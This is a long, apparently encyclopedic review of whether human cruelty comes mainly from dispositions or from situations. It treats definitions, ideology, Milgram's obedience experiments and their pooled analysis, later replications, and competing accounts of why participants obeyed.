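# Situational and dispositional origins of human cruelty

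## What the question means and what would answer it

Psychologists, historians and political scientists have long disagreed about what causes human cruelty. Some point to dispositions, arguing that a few people who are unusually callous or enjoy hurting others do most of the harm. Others point to situations, arguing that ordinary people will do terrible things when they have orders, comrades doing the same, and no easy way out. The dispute covers genocide, massacre, torture and the abuse of prisoners, and the evidence includes laboratory experiments, court records and interviews with killers.

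The question became urgent after 1945, when scholars tried to explain why so many people had joined in the Holocaust. *The Complexity of Evil* (Williams, 2020) traces research on perpetrators, the people who take a direct part in killing or torture, to these attempts. The killing had required many participants. *Hearts of darkness* (Roth, 2004) points out that about half of the victims died by shooting or other conventional means, which required specific acts by individuals. Early explanations focused on character, above all the "authoritarian personality" that Theodor Adorno and colleagues described in 1950. Attention moved to circumstances after the philosopher Hannah Arendt judged Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, to be terrifyingly normal, and the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which volunteers were ordered to give another person electric shocks.

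The answer matters for policy. A prison service can reduce brutality by screening applicants and dismissing abusive guards if the guards' character is the cause, but if the cause is how prisons work, the replacements will soon behave the same way. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo (1973), in *A Study of Prisoners and Guards in a Simulated Prison*, complained that blaming "bad seeds" allowed officials to punish rioters and suspend corrupt staff without changing the system.

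### The basic terms

Cruelty is knowingly causing someone serious suffering, whether for its own sake, as a means to an end, or out of indifference. This definition covers a boy who burns a smaller child to watch him cry, an interrogator who beats a prisoner to get a name, and a camp commander who lets prisoners freeze because ordering blankets is a nuisance. A surgeon may cause as much suffering but is not cruel, because the surgeon does not want the pain, gains nothing by it and keeps it as low as possible.

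Some writers define cruelty more narrowly. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) defends, on philosophical grounds, the view that cruelty is a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering, which psychologists study as everyday sadism. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it settles part of the dispute in advance. If only people who enjoy suffering are cruel, cruelty comes from persons by definition, and a reluctant man who shoots forty villagers on orders does not count as cruel. Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, also holds that cruelty belongs primarily to agents, and prefers to explain harmful acts rather than call the acts themselves cruel. The wider definition is safer for a study of causes, because an investigator can count the acts before deciding what kind of person commits them.

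A disposition, or trait, is a fairly stable tendency that a person shows across many situations, though the person need not act the same way in all of them. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, the personality psychologist David Funder notes that almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, yet the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. People's behavior changes with the situation, but their ranking relative to one another tends to stay the same. A man who is mild at home and brutal at work as a guard may therefore still have a callous disposition, if he is colder than other fathers and rougher than other guards. For this reason, a killer's kindness to his children is weak evidence for or against such a disposition.

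The situation is the set of immediate conditions in which a person acts, such as orders, peers, role, distance from the victim and the chance to leave. A conscript guarding a cell at night, with two older guards who slap the prisoner and a sergeant who looks away, is in a situation that favours cruelty. Roth concedes that nobody has a strict definition of "situation", but replies that experimenters don't need one as long as they can build a setting, vary it and watch what people do. A harder difficulty is that people may perceive the same conditions differently. *Interactionism in Personality and Social Psychology* (Reynolds, Turner and colleagues, 2010) describes a tradition in psychology which holds that the situation as the person perceives it drives behaviour. Two guards may hear the same order, and one may take it for a lawful command while the other thinks it comes from the sergeant's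 private grudge.

Situation and disposition interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose one guard hits prisoners whenever no officer is watching, and another never hits anybody. Supervision changes only the first guard's behavior, and the two guards behave differently only when no officer is watching. The first guard's violence requires both his disposition and the officer's absence, so there is no way to say how much of it each caused.

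Self-selection happens when people with certain traits seek out certain situations, or when recruiters pick them for those situations. If men who like fighting apply for work as nightclub doormen, a city's doormen will be rougher than its other men even before their first night of work.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether cruelty comes "mainly" from persons or from situations combines at least three questions: how many people would take part under given conditions, who takes part and who refuses when everyone faces the same conditions, and who starts the cruelty.

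A hypothetical town shows how much the answers can differ. It has 1,000 men, of whom 5 would beat a stranger in ordinary times. If a militia formed, every man had to serve, and the officers ordered beatings, 600 would obey. To someone asking how many people take part, the situation would seem powerful, because it would raise the number from 5 to 600.

The same men can be sorted into four groups of 250 by how much other people's pain bothers them. In the least bothered group 90 percent obey, in the next two 70 and 50 percent do, and in the most bothered group only 30 percent do. Disposition therefore makes a large difference to which men take part, since a man in the least bothered group is three times as likely to obey as a man in the most bothered one. But the militia exists only because three men with money and a grudge set it up, and without them the number would have stayed at 5. An observer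 who knew only some of these facts about the town could draw a confident and lopsided conclusion about human nature.

Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, calls it a mistake to treat the influence of persons and situations as zero-sum. He returns to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula, B = f(P, S), in which behaviour is a function of the person and the situation together. The formula gives no general answer to which matters more, because that depends on what one compares. Comparing townsmen under the same officer shows differences between the men, while comparing one man's conduct in his kitchen and at a roadblock shows the effect of moving him.

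Who starts the violence is a different kind of question, because it concerns people who act before the pressure exists. An initiator begins or escalates violence without needing pressure from others, and may be a head of state or a corporal who fires first. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) asks separately why leaders initiate mass killing, why subordinates carry it out and why the wider society tolerates it. He observes that only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly because they would have died for refusing. Coercion only partly explains even those cases, because someone higher up decided, without being coerced, that violence was the right course. Initiators can be too few to noticeably change any average and still be the reason the violence happened.

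### Which comparison answers which question

The best way to find out how a situation changes the number of people who take part in cruelty is an experiment that varies the situation and randomly assigns participants to each version. For example, half the participants might receive an order from a man standing beside them and half from a voice on the telephone. Random assignment spreads kind and callous people about evenly between the two groups, and does the same for traits that nobody thought to measure. The balance improves as the groups grow. A difference in behaviour too large to be due to chance must then come from the difference in situation.

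Observing existing institutions cannot separate the effects of a situation from those of the people in it, as Haney and colleagues argued about prisons. Guards in a violent prison may be violent because of the prison or because of who becomes a guard. Existing prisons can therefore never provide a fair test of what the psychologists called the "dispositional hypothesis", which attributes the violence to the nature of guards and inmates. They proposed to build a new prison, fill it with people much like the rest of society, and assign the roles of guard and prisoner by lot.

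Random assignment makes groups comparable only among the people who volunteered for a study. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, made this point about that experiment, whose organisers had advertised for volunteers for a study of "prison life". Random assignment made the guards comparable with the prisoners, but it did not make either group comparable with the men who read the advertisement and did not respond. Experiments of this type also cannot show who starts cruelty, because the experimenter has built the setting and, often, given the orders. And because no experimenter can ethically assign anyone to a real massacre, applying laboratory findings to atrocities always rests on argument.

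To find out which people take part, an investigator does the opposite, holding the situation fixed and comparing the traits of those who go along with the traits of those who refuse. The refusers are essential to this comparison. If twenty torturers all get normal scores on a personality test, that shows a man need not be abnormal to torture, but character may still have made a difference, because the men who asked for a transfer might have scored differently. The traits are best measured beforehand, because a test given after a year of killing, or in a cell before trial, may pick up the effects of the killing or the cell. If the pressure is so strong that everyone complies, even real differences in character will not show in behaviour.

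Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns roles at random, so researchers need records of who entered the situation, such as applications, membership rolls, draft lists and dates of enlistment. Suppose the militia in the invented town takes 200 volunteers instead of everyone, with 120 from the most callous group and 50, 20 and 10 from the others, in descending order of callousness. At the same rates of obedience as before, 156 of the 200, or 78 percent, will carry out the beatings. A historian who treated these volunteers as a representative sample would overstate the town's readiness, which was 60 percent, and would attribute to the officers an increase that recruitment caused.

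Selection can also work in the other direction. Leader Maynard notes that secret police departments, armies and insurgent groups sometimes go to great lengths to keep psychopaths and sadists out. Researchers therefore need to know whether a unit's members were conscripts, volunteers or specially chosen before drawing conclusions from what they did.

Evidence about how violence starts comes mostly from records of who proposed a policy, who acted before any order arrived, and what happened under similar strain where a different person was in charge. Researchers cannot rerun history without a given leader, so judgements about what would have happened are less certain than the results of a good experiment.

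### Where ideology belongs

Leader Maynard defines ideologies as the distinctive political worldviews of individuals, groups and organisations, which supply ideas for interpreting, judging and acting in politics. An ideology might include, for example, the belief that a local minority is plotting with the enemy. Such a belief is not a personality trait, because millions of people of every temperament can share it, and they can pick it up within a few years and drop it after a defeat. It is not part of the immediate situation either, because a person holds it before anyone gives him an order and keeps it when his surroundings change.

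Scholars who divide the causes of cruelty into only situations and dispositions disagree about where ideology belongs. Roth counts beliefs as dispositional because they lie inside the person. He therefore treats Daniel Goldhagen, who argued that a murderous antisemitism among ordinary Germans drove the Holocaust, as a theorist of dispositions, even though Goldhagen held that the perpetrators had absorbed their beliefs from their culture. Another reader could count that culture as part of the circumstances and classify the same evidence as situational. Treating ideology as a separate category avoids this confusion.

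Leader Maynard argues in *Ideology and armed conflict* that ideology works in two ways, as a worldview that people sincerely hold and as part of their social environment, through its norms and institutions. A policeman may privately doubt that the villagers are enemy agents but shoot them anyway, because all his colleagues talk as if they were and his promotion depends on it. The pressure to shoot comes from his colleagues, but the ideology makes these villagers the target, whether or not he believes it.

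An experiment that draws all its participants from one society in one season will miss most of this, because they will have much the same political background. It is more useful to compare groups, places or periods that were under similar pressure but had different ideas. Leader Maynard compares the Ottoman Empire, which committed genocide against the Armenians in 1915–17, with other European empires that had similar worries about their minorities but did not adopt policies of annihilation.

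### The main positions

According to the theory of rare individuals, cruelty comes from a small number of people with unusual traits, such as pleasure in other people's suffering or a marked lack of concern for them. Films and news reports often present a crude version in which all the killers are psychopaths and sadists. Leader Maynard thinks this version cannot explain mass killing, which needs the support or acquiescence of large parts of a society for months or years. In a more careful version that avoids this objection, most participants are ordinary, but a few unusual people start the violence, set its tone and commit far more than their share of it.

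Those who favor situational explanations think that orders, peers and roles can lead almost anyone into cruelty. Williams quotes Philip Zimbardo, who led the mock prison study, as writing that any of us could commit any deed that any human being has ever committed, in the right or wrong circumstances. Roth, who defends a situational account, admits that it has to explain both why people agreed to murder innocents at all and why many who were under no compulsion did it with relish. He calls the second the "smile problem".

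Perpetrators' enthusiasm is less puzzling if they are willing believers. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, suggest that tyranny may arise when people identify with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous. On this view, participants know what they are doing and think it is right. Goldhagen's thesis is related but much stronger, because it treats one particular hatred as a sufficient motive. Such theories have difficulty explaining participants who seem reluctant, bored or interested mainly in loot.

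Interactionists hold that the same situation affects people differently depending on what they bring to it, and that people choose and alter their situations as well as react to them. Williams describes his own work as interactionist. In *Beyond the banality of evil*, Haslam and Reicher (2007) turn the idea into a research programme on who is drawn to oppressive groups, how membership changes them, and how they come to influence others. Few psychologists would now deny that both persons and situations matter, but that claim is too vague to be worth testing until someone specifies which traits matter, in which situations, and by how much.

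## Obedience experiments: how many people comply, and when

Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 are the best-known evidence that ordinary people will hurt a stranger because someone tells them to. Milgram repeatedly varied the conditions and counted how many people obeyed, so the experiments mainly help answer how many people take part in cruelty under given conditions.

### The procedure

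Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) described the first full version of the experiment. He used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns for what he called a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50 for coming, which he could keep whatever happened afterwards.

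At the laboratory the participant met two men working for Milgram. A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant pretended to be another volunteer. The experimenter said he wanted to find out how punishment affects learning, and had the participant and the accountant draw slips of paper from a hat to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the accountant was always the learner. The experimenter then strapped him into a chair in an adjoining room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

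The participant sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above the switches went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The participant received a real 45-volt sample shock, but the learner never received any. The participant read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. For each wrong answer, he had to announce the voltage and then give a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

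In this first version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded once more after 315 volts and then went silent. Milgram soon added vocal protests. In his script in *The Perils of Obedience*, the learner grunts at 75 volts, complains loudly at 120, demands at 150 to be let out, screams in agony at 285 and soon afterwards falls silent.

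When a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order: "Please continue" or "Please go on"; "The experiment requires that you continue"; "It is absolutely essential that you continue"; and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session ended. The obedience rate is the share of participants who continued to 450 volts.

### The forecast

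Before running the experiments, Milgram asked people to predict the results. Psychiatrists predicted that most participants would stop by 150 volts, that 4 percent would reach 300, and that a pathological fringe of about one in a thousand would give the maximum shock. Fourteen Yale psychology students, asked to imagine 100 Americans taking part, predicted on average that 1.2 percent would do so.

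The psychiatrists' forecast follows from a crude version of the theory of rare individuals. If only a sadist would give a screaming man 450 volts, and one person in a thousand is such a sadist, Milgram would have had to test about a thousand people to find one who would do it. In the first version of the experiment, 26 of 40 participants gave 450 volts, and in the version with the learner's voice, 25 of 40 did.

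The obedient participants did not look as if they were enjoying themselves, either. Milgram saw men sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the first 40 laughed nervously, three of them in uncontrollable fits, and afterwards they were careful to explain that the laughter didn't mean they had liked it.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only abnormal people will do serious harm on instruction. It does not contradict the more careful version of the theory, because the experimenter planned and ordered the harm, so participants did not have to think of it themselves. Fourteen men stopped, none of them before 300 volts, when the pounding began. Five refused to go beyond that point, and four more stopped one switch later.

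### How the conditions changed the rate

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment with 780 participants in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, recovered the results from Milgram's papers in the Yale archive. (This is Nick Haslam, not the Haslam who writes with Reicher.) The table lists the versions most relevant to the argument. Unless noted otherwise, the learner sits in another room and the participant can hear him protest.

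| What the participant faced | Went to 450 volts | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Learner protests aloud (the baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Same as the baseline, with women as participants | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15 |
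| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 | 72.5 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |

Compliance varied widely between versions of the experiment. When participants only had to read out the words while another "volunteer" gave the shocks, all but three stayed to the end. This version most resembles the work of a clerk or driver in a larger operation, who contributes to the harm without inflicting it himself. When two other teachers walked out on the experimenter, 36 of 40 participants eventually refused to continue as well. The baseline figure is a poor guide to what similar people did in either version.

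Small differences between versions deserve less attention, because they can come from chance or from an actor's manner. In two versions Milgram used the same script and changed only the actors, and the number of obedient participants went from 26 of 40 to 20 of 40. There was a similar difference, from 26 to 19, when he moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, a result textbooks often cite as proof that a prestigious setting increases obedience.

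Milgram also ran the versions one after another between August 1961 and May 1962, so comparing them requires assuming that he recruited similar people throughout. That assumption seems safe enough for a difference as large as 25 against 4, but rather less safe for 25 against 20.

### Free choice and the wish to hurt

The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that many people have a hidden wish to hurt others and the orders merely give them an excuse to act on it.

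To test this, Milgram kept the procedure but let participants choose any shock level for each of 30 wrong answers. The experimenter made clear that they could use the highest switches. The average shock was under 60 volts, below the point where the learner first grunts. According to Milgram, 28 of the 40 participants never went above 75 volts, and 38 never went above 150, where the learner first protests strongly. One of the remaining two went to 325 volts and the other to 450.

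When participants could choose the shock level themselves, the typical participant had permission to hurt the learner and didn't use it, so the orders must have caused most of the severe shocks in the baseline version. Participants might still have wanted to hurt the learner but held back because they would have had nobody else to blame for choosing 450 volts. Another version provides evidence against this explanation, though not decisive evidence. Three teachers, two of them actors, each proposed a shock level, and the learner received the lowest of the three. The actors spoke first and always proposed increasing the shock, so a participant who wanted to hurt the learner could agree with them and share some of the blame. Only 7 of 40 participants went up to 450 volts.

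The two exceptions in the free-choice version chose severe shocks without being asked to, roughly as the theory of rare individuals predicts a few people will. But one person in 40 is too few to establish a base rate. By standard statistical methods, the true share could be anywhere from less than 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. Milgram's experiments are therefore good evidence that such people are a minority, but they give only a rough idea of how small that minority is.

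A modern experiment produced the same contrast with a milder harm. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023, *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*) told participants to drop live beetles into a coffee grinder and switch it on. A false bottom protected the beetles. Under plain instructions, 22 of 23 people complied, but only 7 of 22 did when the experimenter kept reminding them that the decision was theirs. In a second experiment, 22 of 31 complied under plain instructions and 11 of 30 with the reminders. The experimenter still asked the reminded participants to continue, which put them under more pressure than Milgram's participants who chose freely. This may be why about a third of the reminded participants complied.

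### The pooled analysis

Comparing versions two at a time makes poor use of the data, because each version had only 20 or 40 participants and many differed from the baseline in more than one way. Haslam and colleagues therefore combined them. They excluded two versions in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter, which left 21 versions and 740 people, of whom 323 (43.6 percent) were obedient. That figure is an average over the situations Milgram tried, and it would have been lower if more of the participants had been in versions with rebellious peers, so it doesn't measure the share of humanity that obeys.

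They then coded each version for 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was in the room, and used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of obedience with the others held constant. Eight features had reliable effects:

- Obedience fell when the experimenter gave no explicit order to raise the shocks, when two experimenters disagreed, and when the experimenter was away.
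- It fell when fellow teachers refused.
- It fell as the learner came physically closer, and when he was a friend or relative. It rose when someone else pressed the switch.
- It was higher, oddly, when the person in charge was a fellow volunteer and not a scientist.

Leaving out the order had the strongest effect. By the model's estimate, it cut the odds of going to the end to about one-sixteenth of what they would otherwise have been, while peers who refused cut them to about one-twelfth. The effect of peers who urged the participant on was too weak to be sure of. The participant's sex, the learner's heart trouble and the prestige of the building made no reliable difference.

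Haslam and colleagues suspect that the odd result about fellow volunteers is a statistical accident, because some of the features overlap. The result still casts doubt on a common reading of Milgram, that people obey scientists and ignore their equals. When a fellow volunteer took charge and set the shock levels, 11 of 20 participants went to the end, compared with 4 of 20 when he only suggested levels. The difference seems to have depended on whether anyone gave an order.

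Features relating to the experimenter and features relating to the learner had about equal weight in the model. An explanation based only on the power of authority, or only on distance from the victim, will therefore miss about half of what influenced whether people obeyed.

Flaws in the experiments limit the analysis. Several features, including the rebellious peers and the friend or relative, occur in only one version each, so the model can't separate their effects from those of anything else unique to that version. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so the pressure was less uniform than Milgram's description suggests. Participants also differed in how strongly they believed the shocks were real, and the model doesn't account for this.

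### Are these effects large?

Psychologists compare the effects of situations and traits by expressing both as correlations, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. (They can also be negative, when one thing rises as the other falls.) Take the version in which the learner only pounded on the wall, where 26 obeyed and 14 refused, and the version in which the participant held his hand to the plate, where 12 obeyed and 28 refused. Across both versions 38 people obeyed and 42 refused. The correlation between the version and obedience is

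(26 × 28 − 14 × 12) / √(40 × 40 × 38 × 42) = 560 / 1,598 ≈ 0.35.

Because the groups are equal in size and about half of the 80 people obeyed, the result almost equals the difference between 65 and 30 percent.

In 1983 Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer calculated correlations for Milgram's results on the distance of the experimenter and the victim, and for two other famous lines of research, on how incentives change attitudes and why bystanders fail to help. The correlations, reported again in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019), fell between 0.36 and 0.42. At the time, critics were dismissing personality traits because their correlations with behaviour seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40, an argument that *The Person-Situation Debate* also describes. The same argument would dismiss Milgram's results, since their correlations are of about the same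 size.

Some readers concluded that situations were weak too. Funder and Ozer call this a misreading, since nobody doubted that the classic experiments were important. They wanted critics to stop treating a correlation of 0.40 as trivial. In later surveys of published research, the average effect was 0.21 in both social psychology, which mostly studies situations, and personality psychology. Both averages are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

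Suppose a test of callousness correlated at 0.35 with obedience, and half of all participants obeyed. About 67 percent of the more callous half would obey, compared with 33 percent of the others. An investigator could predict obedience about as well from this test as from knowing whether the victim was behind a wall or within reach.

But the figure of 0.35 depends on which two versions of the experiment are compared. The same formula gives 0.64 when the baseline is compared with the free-choice version, and 0.83 when the version in which someone else presses the switch is compared with the one with rebellious peers. Correlations for traits similarly depend on how much the people in the sample differ. Funder and Ozer's calculation refutes the general claim that traits have much weaker effects than situations. It can't show that the two are equally strong, because there is no natural pair of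 situations or people to compare.

A correlation also does not measure how many people obeyed. Psychiatrists predicted that one person in a thousand would obey, but 25 of 40 did. That gap would be just as striking if changing the situation had never made any difference.

### Replications, and the limit of 150 volts

Milgram reported that when others repeated the experiment in Princeton, Munich, Rome, South Africa and Australia, obedience was somewhat higher than in New Haven, with 85 percent obeying in Munich. Ethics boards later made such work very difficult. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, counted psychologist Jerry Burger's experiments as the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades.

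Burger got approval by stopping at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In his basic version, 28 of 40 people (70 percent) were ready to go on after hearing that demand, compared with 33 of 40 in the corresponding version of Milgram's. Refusals rose from 7 to 12, but groups of 40 are too small to show whether obedience had really fallen. Burger also had one actor refuse in front of the participant. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience. In Milgram's experiment, the participant had seen two people refuse.

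Burger chose 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who ignored the learner's first demand to stop also ignored the later ones. In the version that Burger copied, 26 of the 33 who passed this point continued to 450 volts. A shortened experiment can therefore show whether people today ignore that first demand as often as people did in 1962, and whether a change in the situation makes them stop early.

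An experiment that stops at 150 volts cannot show how many people would go to the end. Estimating that from Milgram's figure, 26 of the 33 people who passed 150 volts, assumes that people who pass that point today would then behave as his participants did, and nobody has been allowed to check this with the same method. A shortened experiment also misses anything that makes people refuse late. In Milgram's first version, nobody stopped before 300 volts, so a session that ended at 150 would have counted all 40 men as obedient, including the 14 who later refused.

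Two Polish experiments need to be read with this in mind. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) tested 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69, using ten switches. According to a summary by SPSP, an association of personality and social psychologists, 90 percent were willing to go to the last switch. Three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman as when he was a man, but there were only about eight refusals, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. The 90 percent should be compared with Milgram's figure for 150 volts. Comparing it with his 65 percent for 450 volts would give the false impression that obedience had risen.

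The second experiment tried to make participants feel responsible for the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that Milgram's "teachers" only tested the learner. They had 40 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables, while another 40 met him only as examiners. Thirty-six examiners and 31 teachers pressed all ten switches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, which suggests that the teachers were more reluctant. Grzyb and Dolinski exaggerate when they write that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" behaviour, but they may be right that some of the reluctant teachers would have refused at higher voltages. Their version was milder than Burger's in that it left out the learner's final cry to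 be released. Their participants also heard or read at least three times that they could leave and keep the money.

A French team avoided the problem by using the full range of shocks, with a television host in place of the scientist. Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, invited 76 people from the Paris area to try out a new game show in a real studio with an audience of about 100. The team paid each participant 40 euros and offered no prize. Participants asked the questions and gave supposed shocks of 20 to 460 volts to an actor playing the contestant when he made mistakes. In the standard version, 26 of 32 people (81 percent) continued to the maximum shock.

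The team then looked for conditions that would weaken the host's authority. In one version, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and said the game was immoral and should stop, but the host dismissed her and 14 of 19 participants still finished. Believing that the show would be broadcast also made little difference, and 13 of 18 finished. When the host left the stage at 80 volts, only 2 of 7 continued to the last shock. Seven people is a very small sample, and the team added this version late, after noticing that the assistant's protest was having no effect. Still, the drop is consistent with what happened when Milgram's experimenter left the room.

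The audience had little influence. If a participant resisted four prods, the host appealed to the crowd, which called for the game to go on. Of the 16 participants who heard this appeal in the three versions where the host stayed, one gave in. These 16 had already held out against the host, so the crowd might have had more effect on less determined people. In Milgram's experiments, too, peers who urged the participant on added little to the experimenter's orders.

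Virtual reality offers another way to use the full range of shocks, since nobody needs to be deceived. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had 34 people give 20 shocks to a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three of them could see her and hear her protest, and 17 of these gave every shock. The other 11 communicated with her by text and saw no protests, and all of them gave every shock. Twelve of those who could see her said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. Heart rates rose during the session among those who could see her, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, was higher than in the text group.

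Every participant knew the woman did not exist, so 17 of 23 is not an obedience rate in Milgram's sense, and Slater and colleagues did not set out to measure one. Their results do support Milgram's finding about distance from the victim. Six people stopped early for her sake, though they knew she was a computer program, and all six could see and hear her.

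## Why participants continued, and who refused

A participant who pressed the 450-volt switch may have thought the experimenter was responsible for what happened, believed in the research, suspected a trick, or felt that he couldn't get out. Milgram's counts of how many people obeyed don't distinguish between these reasons. This matters because a participant who was sure the learner felt nothing was not being cruel. Since Yale opened Milgram's archive in the 1990s, researchers have searched his recordings and questionnaires for evidence of why people continued.

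### The agentic state

Milgram's eventual explanation, in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, was that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job properly, but not for what the job does to the victim.

Some participants did talk this way. As soon as a session ended, the actor who played the experimenter interviewed the participant and secretly recorded the conversation. *Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) analysed 91 of these interviews, 46 with people who had gone to 450 volts and 45 with people who had refused. Just under 60 percent of the obedient participants said at least once that they had been following instructions (Jarrett, 2017, *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not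 really dangerous*). But people might also say this to avoid blame. *Just following orders?* (2017), another study of the interviews, treats obedience as a justification participants gave when they had to account for themselves, not as a finding about their state of mind.

The participants' distress is harder to fit into the theory. People who had handed over responsibility should have had little reason to tremble or object, yet many obedient participants did both. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience experiments* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 recordings in which both obedient and defiant participants tried to resist the experimenter. Milgram could reply that these people had only partly entered the agentic state. But he never measured that state separately from the obedience it was supposed to explain, so it is hard to say what would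 have proved him wrong.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that people obey more readily when they feel less responsible. Reminders of responsibility sharply reduced compliance in the beetle experiment by Götz and colleagues, although the teaching session that Grzyb and Dolinski added had no clear effect.

### Engaged followership

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants knew what they were doing and continued because they identified with the experimenter's cause. On their theory, engaged followership, a participant could hate hurting the learner and still think that advancing science justified it. With other colleagues, they looked for evidence in questionnaires that Milgram mailed to participants in the weeks and months after the experiments. In *Happy to have been of service* (2015), they reported that many respondents were pleased to have helped with important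 research.

Participants explained themselves differently minutes after the session than in the later questionnaires. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient people Hollander and Turowetz studied mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only 6 of all 91 participants used the words "science" or "scientific". About 10 percent said they had been keeping their side of a contract. The most common explanation, which 72 percent gave at least once, was that the learner had not really come to harm. Jarrett points out that people filled in the questionnaires after Milgram had told them what the study was for, so their enthusiasm may have come from what he told them.

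Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviews put participants on the defensive, and that people answering an implied accusation had little occasion to praise science. They also noted that many obedient participants said they trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and they took this trust as a sign of shared identity. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, still thought that participants obeyed for several reasons and that engaged followership was only one of them.

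The point about defensive questioning is fair, but it casts doubt on all the reasons participants gave in the interviews. Counting trust as identification is less convincing, because people trust pilots and pharmacists without sharing a cause with them. If both enthusiasm for science and ordinary trust in a scientist count as support for the theory, very little evidence could count against it.

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy used recordings of 136 sessions to check how well participants carried out the memory test that was supposed to justify the shocks. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes their study, which appeared in *Political Psychology*. For each shock, the participant had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation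 when someone skipped a step or made it pointless, for example by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences on average. Those who quit had broken it in 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed.

These results are hard to reconcile with engaged followership, because someone who hurts a stranger for the sake of a memory experiment should care whether the memory test works. Participants who talked over the screams ruined the test and guaranteed another shock, because the learner couldn't answer a question he couldn't hear.

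However, the gap between the two groups could arise simply because obedient participants stayed longer. Violations were rare early on, rose as the learner's protests grew, and stayed common after he fell silent. Obedient participants went through all of these stages, while many of the others left before violations were most common. Suppose that everybody breaks the procedure in 20 percent of the first ten sequences and in 60 percent of all later ones. Someone who gives 30 shocks will average 47 percent and someone who stops after 15 will average 33 percent, even though their violation rates were the same at every stage. The two averages therefore can't show that obedient participants were more careless under the same conditions. Kaposi and Sumeghy also found that no obedient participant followed the procedure perfectly, but this is less remarkable given that 30 shocks required 150 steps.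 They acknowledge that motives can't be determined from the tapes, and that stress or forgetfulness might explain the violations.

A more direct test is to change how worthy the cause seems. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) told some participants that an unpleasant online task would advance neuroscience, and others that it would advance social science. In two studies people persisted longer for neuroscience, but in a third they did not. The paper suggests that this was because the third study took place in late 2020, when social science seemed important for controlling COVID-19. That may be right, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the result.

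### Doubts about the shocks

Perhaps so many obedient participants said that the learner had come to no harm because they never believed they were hurting him. The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland raised this objection in 1968, as Russell (2024) recounts in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*. They argued that participants must have realised, if only vaguely, that a university would not let anyone be seriously injured in its laboratory. Milgram answered that 80 percent of participants later said they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real.

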